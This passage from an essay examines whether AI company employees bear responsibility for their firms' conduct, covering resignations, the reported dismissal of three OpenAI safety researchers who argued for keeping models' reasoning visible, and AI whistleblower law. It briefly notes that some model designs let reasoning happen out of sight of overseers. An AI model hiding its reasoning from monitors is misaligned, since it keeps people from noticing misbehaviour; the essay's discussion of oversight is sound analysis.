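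Benton writes that if people in this position leave, less conscientious people may replace them, but if they stay, they "risk participating in enormous harm themselves". The case for staying therefore depends heavily on whether they can change anything.

Curi gives some evidence that AI staff can influence their companies. The best researchers are so scarce that companies have offered a few of them pay worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and executives don't want to lose them. OpenAI staff say they helped move the company from resisting regulation to working with lawmakers, and it recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. An OpenAI spokesperson instead attributed the company's policies to how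 quickly its technology is advancing. Executives were also facing a political backlash, so the staff don't deserve all the credit. These decisions were all about politics, and they don't show that staff could stop a dangerous release.

Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff two days after Coxon resigned. The coalition aims to help workers collectively hold companies to their safety commitments. Mishkin also encouraged people who stayed to think about how to use their leverage. A group like this could help employees who, like Sam in Collins's example, don't act because they don't expect their colleagues to.

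AI staff can only object to what they know about. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, criticises Anthropic for privately promoting a draft federal law that would restrict what American states can do about AI. He urges staff to speak against it, but complains that the secrecy made it hard for them to object earlier. Anthropic has since said it will rewrite some of the language about the states. By then it had also faced heavy criticism online, so it is hard to tell how much influence its staff had.

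### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had argued for keeping AI systems' reasoning visible to people. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which helps staff notice misbehaviour, but some new designs would let models do more of this reasoning out of sight. Balesni had written a proposal that companies avoid such designs, and had discussed it with a board member and a senior executive.

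According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI was investigating a leak about the design of its models. In September its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones, and saw that some of them had set messages to disappear on the app Signal. The messages were to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who had helped METR investigate the Hugging Face attack. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to reporters. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at the same time and dismissed them.

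| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports being given | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He dealt with an outsider through unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | OpenAI had authorised him to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt, and he removed company secrets first |
| Wang | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access, opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it |

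OpenAI's public account is less specific. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals weren't about safety concerns or speaking out. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that the company later referred to a "pattern of misconduct" without publishing details. A spokeswoman said that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email itself, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong. All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders.

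Critics find the explanation hard to believe. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Koch (2026) point out that OpenAI had just promised to work with independent evaluators when it dismissed the man who had been a point of contact for one of them. Wiblin thinks giving each researcher a different reason at the same hour made the reasons look like pretexts.

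OpenAI's account could still be true. Its model designs are very valuable to competitors, and Anthropic also tells its staff not to share such designs with METR. A company can't easily publish the evidence from a leak investigation without revealing what it is trying to protect. But OpenAI could have told the three in writing what they had done, and they say it never did. The critics who wrote the article also have their own commitments, since they help AI whistleblowers.

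Both sides could also be partly right. The researchers may have broken a rule that OpenAI would have overlooked if they had been less troublesome. To judge this, outsiders would need to know how OpenAI treats other employees who discuss work on Signal. Korbak says that disappearing messages are a basic security precaution throughout Silicon Valley. Balesni said that part of him hoped the explanation was only a badly run investigation by tired and suspicious people.

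The firings affect other staff whatever OpenAI's motives were. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Wang warned her former colleagues that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next. Korbak says that people still at OpenAI have told him they are afraid to do either. This is second-hand evidence from someone with a grievance, but the fear would be reasonable, because employees who don't know which rule the three broke can't be sure they are following it themselves.

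### Did they act because they felt responsible?

Incidents probably explain the timing of these events better than a sense of shared responsibility does. Hubinger had worked on the risks for almost ten years, and Benton says that many of his colleagues at Anthropic were terrified of the systems they were building. When Coxon resigned, one employee wrote in a group chat that he had said only "what we've all been saying". If private concern were enough, people would have spoken out long before September. The Hugging Face attack and METR's report on it were new, and Coxon then set an example.

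Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for regulation, says that people had kept quiet because they were afraid of seeming too alarmist or extreme. This resembles the behaviour of bystanders who take each other's silence as a sign that speaking up would look foolish. Speaking up becomes less risky once someone else has done it. This isn't quite diffusion of responsibility, because they weren't leaving the job to a colleague.

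A feeling of responsibility may still explain who acted. Benton's phrase about "participating in enormous harm" is close to Kutz's view that people are accountable for what they help a group do. But Benton uses it to describe his friends' dilemma, and his own reasons are mostly about what METR can achieve. Coxon talks about danger and loss of control, and Robinson about professional standards. Judging by the reasons they give, these people seem more concerned with preventing future harm than with their share of blame for anything their company has done.

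Balesni's behaviour before his dismissal best matches Collins's membership duties. He used his position to press the company towards a safer policy, and took the matter to people who could adopt it. But this was also close to what OpenAI employed him to do, so he could have done it without feeling any share in the company's guilt.

It would help to ask people who resign whether they would still have left if they had been certain that someone less careful would replace them. Those who wanted only to stop taking part would say yes, while those who cared only about results would usually say no, unless they could do more good elsewhere.

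These events give some support to Pettit's argument that blaming a company makes its members improve it. After the Hugging Face attack became public, some employees pressed their executives to pause development. But many of them thought the technology could kill them and their families, which is a strong motive even for someone who feels no responsibility. The same criticism might have had much less effect in a less frightening industry.

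### The people who say nothing

We can't tell from the public record how most AI staff see their responsibility. Reporters hear from employees who are willing to talk, and the Irish Times' account of the reaction inside the companies relies on about a dozen of them. Even a thousand signatures are hard to interpret, since Google alone has well over 100,000 employees, though only some of them work on AI. By comparison, more than nine in ten of OpenAI's staff signed the 2023 letter to its board. Staff who are satisfied with their company's caution have little reason to write an essay about it, and some who are worried may be too frightened to. Others may be objecting effectively in meetings that nobody reports.

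Resignations can also weaken the teams that people leave, even when only a few go. In an invented example, a team of five reviews safety tests. Two careful members each have a 60 per cent chance of questioning a shortened test, and the other three each have a 10 per cent chance. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them speaks up is 88 per cent. If the two careful members resign and the company replaces them with people like the other three, it falls to 41 per cent.

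The departures may do enough good elsewhere to make up for this. Coxon resigned four days before Anthropic's chief executive published an essay calling for slower AI development. Public concern may have hurried or strengthened the essay, though the chief executive may well have been planning it anyway. At METR, Benton will still examine AI companies and may have more freedom to publish what he finds. A researcher who leaves for an unrelated job gives up her influence over the next release and may gain nothing in return.

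### What whistleblower law covers

Ordinary American whistleblower laws protect people who report that their employer has broken the law. These laws do little for AI staff, who mostly worry about things that are legal. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this complaint in an open letter in June 2024 (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million of equity in OpenAI by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, so publicity protected him more than the law did.

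California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act gives more protection to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. But the report has to go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with power over the employee or the problem. In the release example, the Act would probably cover the evaluator but not the head of product. The Act doesn't protect someone for talking to a journalist or an outside evaluator. It might therefore protect the three OpenAI researchers for the concerns they raised internally, but not for their messages to Greenblatt.

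A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover more people. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. They would need only a reasonable belief that their report was correct. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November. A separate House package also includes support for AI whistleblowers, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported later in November.

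Even a good law helps only an employee who can show why she lost her job. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections. She denies discriminating against him. Outsiders can't tell who is right. If OpenAI did retaliate against her, a court might eventually award her money, but it couldn't restore her influence over the launch.

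### When objecting costs a job

If a release might kill thousands of people, the duty to disavow it that Collins describes could well require an employee to risk her salary. But a company would be unwise to depend on employees doing so, because an employee might lose her job and still change nothing. A researcher with several job offers can take that risk far more easily than a junior evaluator who has rent to pay but may know more about the test.

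An evaluator who is dismissed for objecting also loses the role in which she was supposed to do her duty, so she can't question the next test. This gives even a brave and selfless person a reason to save her objection for something worse, and she may keep putting it off because something worse could always come later.

Staff who reasonably fear dismissal have a better excuse for staying silent. But the company can't excuse its ignorance by claiming that nobody warned it, because it made warnings dangerous to give. If the evaluator in the release example had just seen three colleagues lose their jobs for reasons nobody would explain, she might have added a second caveat to her warning, which would have made the report even easier for the committee to approve.
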